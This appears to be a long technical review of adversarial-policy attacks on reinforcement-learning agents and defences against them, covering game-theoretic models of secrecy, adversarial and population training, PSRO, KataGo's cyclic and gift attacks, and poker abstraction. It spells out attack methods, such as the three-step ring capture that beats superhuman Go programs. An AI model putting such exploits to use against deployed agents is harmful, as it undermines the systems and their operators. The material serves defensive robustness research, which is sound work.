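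In the simplest version, there are two searchers, one open system and one closed system. Each searcher picks one system without knowing the other's type, skill or choice. A win is worth $V_B$ to a malicious searcher and a smaller amount, $V_G$, to a good one. Searcher $i$ prefers the closed system only if

$$V_i\,\bigl(P_{\text{closed}} - P_{\text{open}}\bigr) > k,$$

where $V_i$ is the searcher's reward and the $P$s are the chances of winning each system. The closed system may offer a better chance because it has fewer visitors. Suppose the cost is 1 and the closed system raises the chance of winning by 0.4. A malicious searcher with a reward of 4 gains 1.6 from the better chance, which covers the cost. A good searcher with a reward of 2 gains only 0.8 and stays with the open system.

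The cost of examining a closed system therefore deters good searchers more than malicious ones. Park and Park prove that if $V_B$ is at least $2k$, a weakness found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by a malicious searcher than a weakness found in the open system.

But a closed system is also more likely to escape attention altogether, which is an advantage. Park and Park account for this in a larger model in which the number of searchers is random, their rewards vary, and malicious searchers tend to have higher rewards. They prove that if the expected number of searchers is large enough, and very high rewards are sufficiently more common among malicious searchers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to fall first to a malicious searcher, even counting the cases where nobody finds anything. The result also holds with many systems of different values.

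A rough calculation shows how the effect of secrecy depends on the number of searchers. Suppose all searchers are equally skilled, and malicious ones make up 20% of those examining the open system and 40% of those examining the closed one. Someone is sure to examine the open system, so a malicious searcher wins it 20% of the time. If $m$ people examine the closed system on average, the chance that at least one does is $1 - e^{-m}$, and a malicious searcher wins it with probability $0.4(1 - e^{-m})$. This exceeds 20% when $m$ is above about 0.7. A well-known agent would easily attract that many searchers, but an obscure one might not, and secrecy could then protect it.

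The model depends on at least some good searchers being able to examine open systems at no cost. If every searcher faces even a small cost, the result for very large numbers of searchers may fail, because competition drives out all but the most motivated searchers and the mix of good and malicious ones can become the same everywhere. Park and Park expect open systems to remain safer in practice, since a small cost barely changes who searches where when the number of searchers is moderate. The model also assumes that good and malicious searchers have the same range of skills. The system's owner is not a player, so the model leaves out any private testing by the owner.

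Most importantly for trained agents, the model doesn't cover what happens after someone finds a weakness. It assumes that the outcome is safe if a good searcher finds the weakness first, because the owner can then repair it. Park and Park acknowledge that AI tools now find software flaws faster than people can fix them, but argue that this could discourage good searchers and so strengthen their result about who finds a weakness first. However, an early report helps less if no repair follows, because a malicious searcher can find the same weakness later. The case for openness therefore depends partly on whether the owner can repair the agent, and Tseng and colleagues could not find a defence for their Go programs that withstood a new adversary.

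## Keeping the full view and training against attacks

If a defender makes mistakes because of gaps in its training, more training might fill those gaps without hiding any information from the defender. The method that takes the least compute is to vary the situations the defender trains on, before anyone has built an attack. Later methods train it against one adversary and then against many, and each step takes more compute.

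### Wider practice for a robot beside a bystander

Lim and Soh's box-carrying robots trained beside a randomly moving human, then froze when an adversarial human loitered. The human was irrelevant to the task, so masking the human's position would not have removed any information the robots needed.

A robot can learn to ignore a useless input by shrinking that input's weights to zero. Weights are the numbers that set how strongly each input affects the network. Lim and Soh tracked the total size of the weights attached to the human's position during training, and it never reached zero. Later layers of the network could still cancel the input's effect, but that is harder to learn. The robot may also have had little to gain from ignoring the random human's position, because an input that barely changes does little harm.

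By a rough calculation, that human covered little ground. It chose among six actions at each step, four of them moves, so it would typically end a 500-step episode about 18 steps from where it began if there were no walls. The human in Lim and Soh's wider training, which walked 5 to 15 steps before turning, would end about 74 steps away.

The robots that trained beside this second human scored well with all 15 adversarial humans, whereas one of the original robots had lost 6.05 points to an adversary trained against a different robot. The new robots' weights on the human's position also stayed nonzero.

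Lim and Soh do not state whether they trained new adversaries against these robots or reused the old ones. If they reused them, a newly trained adversary might still succeed. Wide coverage is also much harder with a more complicated opponent, as Lim and Soh acknowledge. Ten values for each of the human's two coordinates give 100 combinations, while doing the same for the 24 numbers that describe a humanoid wrestler gives $10^{24}$.

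### Fine-tuning against a known adversary

An adversary can reveal which situations matter when training can't cover them all. Gleave and colleagues tried two ways of *fine-tuning* the You Shall Not Pass runner, which means training it further after its original training. Both used the same settings as their adversary training, including 20 million timesteps. In single training, the runner always faced the adversary. In mixed training, it faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game.

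Single and mixed training both cut the known adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. After single training, however, the runner had lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. After mixed training, the normal blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%, a much smaller loss for the runner than the mask caused.

Both results follow from what the training rewards. Fine-tuning looks for

$$\max_{\pi_d} \sum_i w_i\, v(\pi_d, \pi_i),$$

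where $v(\pi_d, \pi_i)$ is the defender's average result against opponent $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of games it plays against that opponent. Single training puts all the weight on the adversary, so the runner loses nothing in this sum by forgetting how to handle anyone else. Mixed training adds the normal blocker but still gives no weight to adversaries that do not exist yet. A secure defender would need to maximise its result against the worst possible opponent, $\min_{\pi_a} v(\pi_d, \pi_a)$, rather than an average over known ones.

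Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against both fine-tuned runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying down where the runner would trip over them. They also beat the original runner, which suggests that it was already vulnerable to tripping and that the first adversary had found an easier way to win.

Fine-tuning appeared to remove the weakness that let a blocker win without contact, and Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the method on a larger scale. Removing the weakness also makes sight more valuable to the runner, which has to see a blocker in its path to step around it.

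The cost to normal play can be much larger. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks by units that belong to neither side in StarCraft II, a battle game. In a fight between two teams of eight soldiers, these neutral units cut the defending team's wins from 95% to 8%. In a retraining test with three fixed attackers, for which the paper's text and table name different maps, the results were:

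| Defending team | Wins under attack | Wins without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0% | 95% |
| After retraining | 80% | 35% |

Retraining therefore worked against the known attackers but ruined ordinary play. If a share $p$ of games includes the attack, the retrained team wins more games overall only when

$$0.80p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.95(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 43%. The paper's account mentions no normal games mixed into the retraining, so the team may have forgotten normal play in the same way as the runner after single training.

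Training against a stronger adversary might make an agent more robust. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues developed a more effective attack and found that agents retrained against it resisted attacks better. But Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that this test used weaker attacks aimed at the original agent and did not include a new attack on the retrained one.

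### Training against a population

Averaging over more opponents helps only if they differ and keep adapting. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player trains against three fixed opponents, each of which always plays a different move. Every policy then averages 0, including always playing rock, so training does not favour the safe policy of choosing moves uniformly at random. If the opponents can learn, they will all switch to paper against a player who always chooses rock, and the player's score will fall.

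Czempin and Gleave therefore trained a defender against a population of $n$ learning opponents. The opponents had the same network design and goal but started from different random weights. Training alternated between two stages: the opponents first learned against a frozen defender, then the defender learned against all the frozen opponents. Each opponent trained for as many timesteps as the defender, so the full process took $n+1$ times as many timesteps as training the defender alone.

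One test used Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. The defenders trained for 25 million timesteps. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million timesteps of training on average to start winning against defenders trained by self-play. Training defenders against larger populations of opponents generally raised this figure, and with 80 opponents it almost doubled.

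Training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion timesteps in total, compared with 25 million for self-play. The defence therefore used more than 130 extra timesteps for each extra timestep the attacker needed.

Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average. Against self-play defenders, the average adversary got worse after about 20 million timesteps, apparently because its training was unstable. This decline does little to protect those defenders, since an attacker can stop training and use its best saved policy.

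The defence needed much less computation in Simple Push, where both players want to be near a target but only one knows which of two landmarks it is. The other player has to infer the target from its opponent's movements, so the informed player can mislead it. Training a defender in the uninformed role against only two opponents made it much harder to exploit, and took three times as much computation as training it alone. Adversaries needed at least as much training as the defender to gain an advantage, and the advantage was still small after twice as much. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 opponents brought no clear further benefit.

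Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game has, rather than on how many situations can occur. They also argue that making the attacker work even modestly harder can be useful if the defender limits how often outsiders can play against its policy. This limit is a form of concealment that supports a full-observation defence.

The Simple Push attack failed in the original game and succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless messages. Adversaries succeeded when the vocabulary had 50 or more messages and failed when it had fewer than 25. An ideal player would ignore the channel, so a designer could remove it without making play worse. Removing such an input is a better first step than tripling the amount of training.

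More opponents can also make training fail. In other experiments on You Shall Not Pass, the runner and its adversaries took turns training in bursts while the other side stayed frozen. The bursts grew exponentially longer to give each side time to find a good response. With a single adversary, the advantage swung back and forth. When the runner also played a frozen normal blocker in half its games, the scores settled.

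With five adversaries and the normal blocker, the runner usually lost, possibly because its network, which was no larger than each adversary's, could not learn to handle six different opponents. Longer bursts did not reliably make the runner more robust. The experiments also produced new attacks, including a blocker that did the splits, and some of the resulting policies beat one another in cycles.

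### Keeping old opponents in the mix

If each side trains only against the other's latest policy, the two can cycle through the same policies. In rock-paper-scissors, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors and scissors back to rock. *Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, avoids this by keeping the earlier policies. It follows the same loop as the capture-the-flag planner's double-oracle method, but each new entry is a policy trained against the other side's current mixture.

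Starting from rock, both players first add paper. In the game with only rock and paper, each player should always play paper, so both add scissors. With all three moves available, the solution is to play each move equally often, and no new policy can improve on that.

In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to network defence and called the result Flip-PSRO. An attacker and a defender compete for control of resources such as servers, and neither automatically learns when the other has taken one. At each step, a player can wait, spend points to check who controls a resource, or spend more points to take it. Players earn points for each step they control a resource. If taking a server uses 5 points and holding it earns 1 per step, the player must hold it for five steps to break even, so a player who constantly retakes it loses points.

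Each side knows only what its own checks and takeovers have revealed. Flip-PSRO keeps this limited view and trains the defender to use it better, including by deciding when a check is worth making.

| Defender | Average reward against the attackers in the training pool | Average reward against opponents not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-PSRO | 31 | 32 |
| Trained only against the latest opponent | 23 | 14 |
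| Best hand-written rule | 13.8 | Not given |

The two trained defenders did not differ greatly against familiar attackers, but only Flip-PSRO kept its performance against the new ones. This supports keeping old opponents in training. However, Cadet and colleagues describe the unseen attack as a heuristic, meaning a hand-written rule. Nobody had trained it to exploit the defender, so the result is weak evidence of how the defender would perform against an adversary trained to do so.

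### Deploying a pool of policies

A defender can also keep several policies and draw one at random before each game. If it draws policy $\pi_i$ with probability $w_i$, the exploitability of the whole pool satisfies

$$e(\text{pool}) \le \sum_i w_i\, e(\pi_i).$$

The right-hand side lets the adversary use a different best response against each policy. Against the pool, it has to use one policy for all of them, so it can do no better. It can do equally well if a single attack works best against every member, as when the members are identical, or if it can tell immediately which member it is facing. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move is completely exploitable, but a pool that draws evenly from an always-rock, an always-paper and an always-scissors player has an exploitability of 0.

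Ma and colleagues tested pools and two other defences for the predators in the pursuit games where their attacker controls the prey. Retraining the predators against the attack for five rounds did not stop it. Ma and colleagues argue that retraining may move a weakness without bringing the team closer to an equilibrium. Fine-tuning the predators during deployment had only a limited effect, which the researchers attribute to the policy changing too little.

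When the attacker practised against the whole pool, the pool changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3% in all 30 settings. This suggests that the policies in it had similar weaknesses, or that the attacker could adapt to each one during play. When the attacker practised against only a third of the policies, the attack was about 13% less effective on average. The largest reduction was 43%, but in four settings the attack became slightly more effective.

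Most of the protection in this test therefore came from hiding some of the policies. Ma and colleagues recommend making the pools more diverse and regularly replacing their members. Replacing them would be slow, because a team of predators took an average of 18 or 32 hours to train, depending on the learning algorithm, while the corresponding attacks took about 25 or 46 minutes.

### What a guarantee would require

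All the methods so far judge a defender by the adversaries that somebody has trained. If a proof instead shows that a policy's exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$v(\pi_d, \pi_a) \ge v^* - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_a,$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game to the defender. This covers adversaries that nobody has found yet. It promises good results only if $v^*$ is high and $\varepsilon$ is small, and only in the game that the proof describes.

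In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) present what they call a provable defence for two-player games. They report that its agents were more robust than those trained with existing methods and also performed better when there was no attack. Ma and colleagues describe its aim as bringing the defender closer to an equilibrium. *PATROL*'s theory uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds, as in the duopoly.

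*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises PATROL for assuming a single, known adversary. It tested PATROL in a StarCraft II battle with one soldier on each side and attackers that belonged to neither side. An undefended soldier won every game without the attack and 4% of games with it. A soldier trained with PATROL won 98% without the attack and 82% with it. After the number of attackers changed and they retrained, its win rate fell to 38%.

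These numbers show how much protection can disappear when the real situation differs from the one the designer assumed. They do not contradict a guarantee for two-player games, because neutral attackers add a third party. The defended soldier still did far better than the undefended one, but the 38% and 4% are hard to compare directly because the number of attackers changed.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) also offer a defence they call provable, and they allow for an attacker with only partial control over the other agent. Ma and colleagues describe the defence as adversarial training on two timescales, in which one side learns more slowly than the other. This gives the faster side time to approach a best response to each version of the slower one.

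Extending such guarantees to many agents is difficult. Ma and colleagues note that finding even an approximate equilibrium among several competing agents is in a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, since standard methods solve them in time that grows moderately with the size of the game, but the robot games are far too large to write out in full.

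### When the other agent is a partner

Adversarial training fails in a different way when the players share a goal. Suppose two cooks each earn 1 point if they walk round a counter in the same direction and 0 if they choose opposite directions. Either can also block the only exit, which makes both lose 1 point. An adversary trained to lower its partner's score will always block the exit, and the partner learns nothing useful because neither direction helps.

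*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* calls this self-sabotage and prevents it by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy a partner might follow. Blocking the exit is never a best response, so the adversary can only choose which way to walk. A cook who always walks clockwise then meets a partner who walks anticlockwise, and learns that always walking clockwise is a weakness. If neither cook can see the other's choice in time, the safest policy is to choose a direction at random, which earns 0.5 on average with either kind of partner.

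Rational Policy Gradient enforces this rule with an extra agent called a *manipulator*. The adversary trains only to cooperate well with its manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that learning to cooperate with it makes the adversary a bad partner for the defender. To do this, it calculates how its actions will change the adversary's next learning step. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

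In the cooking game Overcooked, the method found a serious weakness in an agent that scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. The agent relied on its partner moving around it clockwise. An adversary that moved anticlockwise brought the score down to 4.6, and the two agents often blocked each other.

The paper also tested several fully trained agents against newly trained adversaries in a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour. The adversaries had to follow the rationality rule. One attack tried to lower the agent's score directly. The other tried to maximise the agent's *regret*, which here means the gap between its score and the score a different agent achieved with the same partner.

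| How the agent trained | Score at the end of training | Against the score-lowering attack | Against the regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training with the rule | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with the rule | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent held up against one attack but did badly against the other, so a designer who ran only the first would have missed the problem. Regret-based training with the rule lost little performance in ordinary play and held up against both attacks, even though they were new. But the experimenters kept the players from seeing each other's positions in this version of the game, to simplify the possible strategies. The results show that training can help agents with a limited view of their partner, but not how well it would protect agents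 that can watch and react.

The rule does not help the You Shall Not Pass runner. In a zero-sum game, an adversary that minimises the defender's score is playing a best response to the defender, so it already satisfies the rule and the method becomes the same as ordinary adversarial training.

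## Go, where both players see the whole board

A Go player who cannot see the opponent's stones can barely play, whereas the runner in You Shall Not Pass can still run without seeing the blocker. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Players need to see the opponent's stones because those stones determine which moves are legal and which groups are in danger, and a single stone can decide whether a group that stretches across the board survives.

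Because both players see the whole board, Go tests defences that keep full observation, and Tseng and colleagues argue that it is a favourable setting for them. The game is zero-sum, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, and the strongest programs already play better than any human. A developer can still restrict access to the program.

### A ring of stones that the program fails to protect

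KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, has a neural network that learned by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses it to look ahead.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained another one, which found the *cyclic attack*:

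1. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, so that the ring lies between two sets of enemy stones.
3. The adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

A human in KataGo's position could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do virtually every time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The patched program lost all 1,048 games it played without search, and 95.7% of games with enough search to play much better than the best humans.

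### What the attack implies for secrecy

Wang and colleagues tried the same adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the adversary plans its moves by simulating KataGo, so it kept mispredicting its new opponents' moves.

The attack transferred much better when people played it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and played it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not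 public.

Keeping the weights secret would not have stopped the expert. Limiting how many games a stranger can play would not have helped much either, because he did not need much practice against his target. Secrecy reduced the automated attack's success from almost every game to about one in twenty, but a person who understood the idea behind the attack could bring the success rate back up.

An attack that fails to transfer can still reveal a shared weakness. Tseng and colleagues later found an adversary that beat one KataGo network but did badly against older ones. KataGo's developer examined the older networks and found that they misjudged the same kinds of position. The adversary had specialised in steering one network into those positions.

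### Training on examples of the attack

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started some of its self-play games from positions that resemble those in the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues report that the resulting program never lost to the original adversary.

They then fine-tuned that adversary against the defended program and raised its win rate back to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The paper does not report how much search KataGo used for the 92% figure. When KataGo used heavy search, the best attack on the May 2024 network won between 56% and 75% of games.

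Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network, which they call the gift attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a blog post about the same experiments, describes how it works. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo needs to recapture at once, but the superko rule forbids it because the move would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary then gets an extra move in the area and rescues a group that had seemed lost.

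In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%, and normal play had improved slightly. But Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned another adversary that beat the May network, using only 293 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor. Training the network had taken about 41,500 such days. The adversary started from an earlier one, and including that one's training raises the total computing time to 9% of the network's.

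### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Adding positions by hand covers only the attacks people have already found. In their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the adversary for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and, to preserve its ordinary skill, played the rest against itself.

The defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues then tested it by training a new adversary that had no access to the versions from earlier rounds and started from a network that did not yet know the cyclic attack. With less than 5% of the defender's training compute, the new adversary learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits of search. It won only 4% when the defender used 4,096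 visits.

This defence weakened the network in normal play. When both versions used 4,096 visits, the undefended original won 66% of games against the defended one, which was still clearly superhuman.

Over the nine rounds, training the defender to stop known attacks took 282 processor-days, while training the adversaries to find attacks took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks.

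### Changing the network's design

KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play as their third defence. With heavy search, the transformer reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

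The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer without having trained against it. After fine-tuning, it won 78%, even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Including its earlier training, the adversary had used more than four times as much compute as the transformer, which had trained only briefly. The adversary also beat a convolutional network trained in the same way, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

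In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results on a narrower test with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, the network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70% to 24%. It also won more ordinary games than a purely convolutional network. But because the games were recorded, the test doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary that adapts to it.

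### What search adds, and where it stops helping

Search gives a program a chance to correct its network's mistakes during play. Each *visit* follows a sequence of possible moves from the current position, adds a new position at the end and records the network's estimate for it. In the AlphaZero design that KataGo builds on, the search chooses which move $a$ to explore next by maximising

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

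Here $Q(a)$ is the average estimate so far after move $a$, and $P(a)$ is the network's estimate of how likely the move is to be a good choice. $N$ is the number of visits to the current position, $n(a)$ is the number of those visits in which the search tried move $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The search therefore favours moves with a high average estimate, or moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried.

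Both terms depend on the network. If it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, $Q$ stays high for moves that ignore the danger, and $P$ may be low for the move that would save the ring. The search corrects these errors only when it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the gift attack involves a blind spot of only two or three moves, so search defends against it more easily than against the cyclic attack. As a simplified example, if three moves look plausible at every turn, looking three moves ahead means checking 27 sequences, but looking 15 moves ahead means checking about 14 million.

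The table shows how often each attack won as the defender's search increased. A dash means the paper's summary of results gives no figure for that setting. The compute column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

| Defender | Attack | Attack's training compute as a share of the defender's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
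| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | — | 97% | — |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | — | — |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | — | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Fine-tuned cyclic, larger ring | 9% | — | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 26% | — | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 5% | 81% | 4% | — |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | 467% | — | — | 78% |

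More search lowered the attack's win rate in every comparison the table allows, but often not by enough to stop the attack. Wang and colleagues gave the undefended 2022 network 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the original attack still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than the defenders' 512 in the table's first column of results, so they might have won because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search. With 64 visits, the gift attack and two fresh attacks on the nine-round defender still won between 55% and 91% of games against defenders using 512.

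The fresh attack's 4% win rate at 4,096 visits is weak evidence that combining training and search makes the defender safe, because another attack in the table won 42% against the same defender with far more search. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

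### Why the weakness might persist

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always plays an opponent with its own strength and tendencies gains little from exploring strange positions, so it may learn a way of judging groups that works in ordinary games but fails on rings.

KataGo's developer explains this in more detail in his comment. Rings are rare in self-play, and they vary in size, how firmly their stones connect and what lies inside them. Self-play produces too few rings for the network to learn every variation, and what it learns about ordinary groups does not carry over well enough. An adversary needs to find only one or two of the many cases the network gets wrong. This would explain why a slight variation on a known attack kept working, even when a human would defend against both versions the same way.

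It remains a hypothesis, and Ju and colleagues' results suggest that self-play cannot be the whole cause. Their convolutional network, the one with the 70% attack probability, learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play. If rings are also rare in human games, a lack of examples could explain both cases. A more direct test would be to train a Go program with a method that produces more varied opponents, such as policy-space response oracles, and attack it. Tseng and colleagues propose this as future work.

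### Where KataGo stands in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The handicap gave him an advantage of about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin had said beforehand that humans cannot beat AI in an even game. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead, and the accounts of the match mention no cyclic attack.

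The match therefore measured KataGo's ordinary strength rather than its exploitability, and the two can differ greatly. The world's best player needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary play, while the expert on Wang's team won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. The results are not directly comparable because they involve different versions of KataGo, and the expert played before KataGo began training against cyclic attacks.

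The May 2024 network is the most recent that Tseng and colleagues attacked. They did not test the stronger networks with a larger design that KataGo was already releasing that month. On 15 September 2026, KataGo's training project reported that it was training new transformer models. A search up to October 2026 found no published attempt to train a new adversary against them. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a transformer alone will not remove the weakness, although they do not rule out that a much deeper one could.

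## Poker, where each player must decide how much of the record to use

Unlike Go, where both players see the whole board, poker hides each player's cards from the other, so the designer of a poker program does not decide whether to hide them. The designer still decides how finely the program distinguishes between situations and how strongly it reacts to what an opponent did in earlier hands. Using more information in either way can make the program easier to exploit, but for different reasons.

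### Merging similar hands

A poker strategy assigns one set of action probabilities to each *information set*, a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. The two-player limit form of Texas Hold'em has about $10^{18}$ game states, which was far too many for the solving methods of 2009. Researchers therefore shrank the game with *card abstraction*, which merges information sets so that the program plays similar hands the same way. Card abstraction is a mask, but it is meant to save computation, and the program learns its strategy with the mask already in place.

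Researchers expected that merging fewer hands would produce a stronger strategy. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested this in Leduc, the miniature poker game in which Kujur's attacker removed legal moves. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts in one chip and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up a shared card, and a second round follows. A player whose card matches the shared card in rank wins, and otherwise the higher card wins.

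Waugh and colleagues merged cards for the defender, for its opponent or for both, and found an equilibrium of the reduced game. They then calculated the exact exploitability of the defender's strategy in the full game. They measured it in *millibets* per hand, or thousandths of the smaller bet. The chip each player puts in at the start is worth 500 millibets.

| What the defender can see | What the opponent can see in the reduced game | Defender's exploitability |
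|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0.0 |
| Its own card, and whether it pairs | Everything | 55.2 |
| The same, with jacks and queens merged | Everything | 69.0 |
| Only whether its card pairs | Everything | 219.3 |
| Pairs, with jacks and queens merged | Pairs, with jacks and queens merged | 272.2 |
| Its own card, and whether it pairs | Its own card, and whether it pairs | 359.9 |
| Everything | Its own card, and whether it pairs | 491.0 |

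Letting both players tell jacks from queens raised the defender's exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Showing the defender everything, without improving the opponent's view, raised it further to 491.0. A defender that knew nothing about its own card until the shared card appeared was much less exploitable, at 219.3, because it had prepared for an opponent that saw everything.

A reduced game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have returned a bad one. Waugh and colleagues checked this by finding the least exploitable equilibrium of each game. That equilibrium still had an exploitability of 357.7 in the game that separates jacks from queens.

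### Why more detail can hurt

The same effect appears in a game from the paper that is small enough to solve by hand. The defender picks a row and the adversary picks a column at the same time. The number in the cell is the defender's score.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the designer prepares the defender for an adversary that can only play c. If the defender can only play B, it scores 5 against c and at least 5 in the full game. If the defender can also play A, the solver chooses A, which scores 8 against c. The real adversary then plays d, and the defender scores 0.

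In the full game, the best strategy plays row A one time in nine and guarantees an average of $5\tfrac{1}{3}$, so A is not a bad option in itself. Adding it did harm because the solver used it to exploit a limitation that the real adversary did not have. Finer card information can do harm in the same way.

Waugh and colleagues prove that if the solver gives the opponent its full view and all its options, more detail for the defender never makes the defender's equilibrium strategy more exploitable. The reason is the same as for why masking never helps an ideal defender in a zero-sum game. The first four rows of the Leduc table are consistent with this result. However, solving a large form of poker with even one player at full detail is usually infeasible.

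A designer who trains a masked and an unmasked defender against the same weak opponents may likewise find the masked one safer. Training against stronger opponents might reverse this result, so it would not prove the extra information was harmful.

Programs that used finer detail seemed to do better in competitions. Waugh and colleagues note that, roughly speaking, the program that solved the largest reduced game won each annual computer poker competition. But Davis (2015) cites extensive evidence that exploitability can correlate poorly with results against a variety of opponents, so these wins do not show that the programs were hard to exploit.

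A poker program can also discard some of its earlier observations as the game goes on, as in *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* (Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2009). Some solving methods then lose their guarantees or stop being well defined, but the approach can still help in practice.

### Using the opponent's record

An equilibrium strategy depends on the bets in the current hand but not on how the opponent played earlier hands. In a two-player zero-sum game, it guarantees at least the value of the game but may miss easy gains. Against someone who always folds, raising every time earns much more than any equilibrium strategy, because equilibrium strategies sometimes fold bad hands.

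That example comes from Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*. Their alternative is *opponent modelling*, in which the program estimates the opponent's strategy from its past play and responds to the estimate. The program plays a near-equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands while counting the opponent's actions in each publicly visible situation. It then plays a best response to its model, which it updates every 50 hands. It estimates the probability of action $a$ in a given situation as

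$$\hat p(a) = \frac{5\,p^*(a) + c(a)}{5 + n},$$

where $p^*(a)$ is the probability under the near-equilibrium strategy, $c(a)$ is how often the opponent has taken the action there, and $n$ is the number of observations. If the near-equilibrium strategy raises half the time and the opponent has not raised in five opportunities, the estimate is 25%. After 95 opportunities without a raise, it is 2.5%.

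The program won more than the near-equilibrium player against all seven opponents. Against Tommybot, an entrant in the 2009 competition, it won 1,054 millibets per hand, while the near-equilibrium player won 552. But four of the opponents followed trivial rules, and Ganzfried and Sandholm chose the other three because they had done poorly in competition. They warn that a strong opponent might be able to exploit the program.

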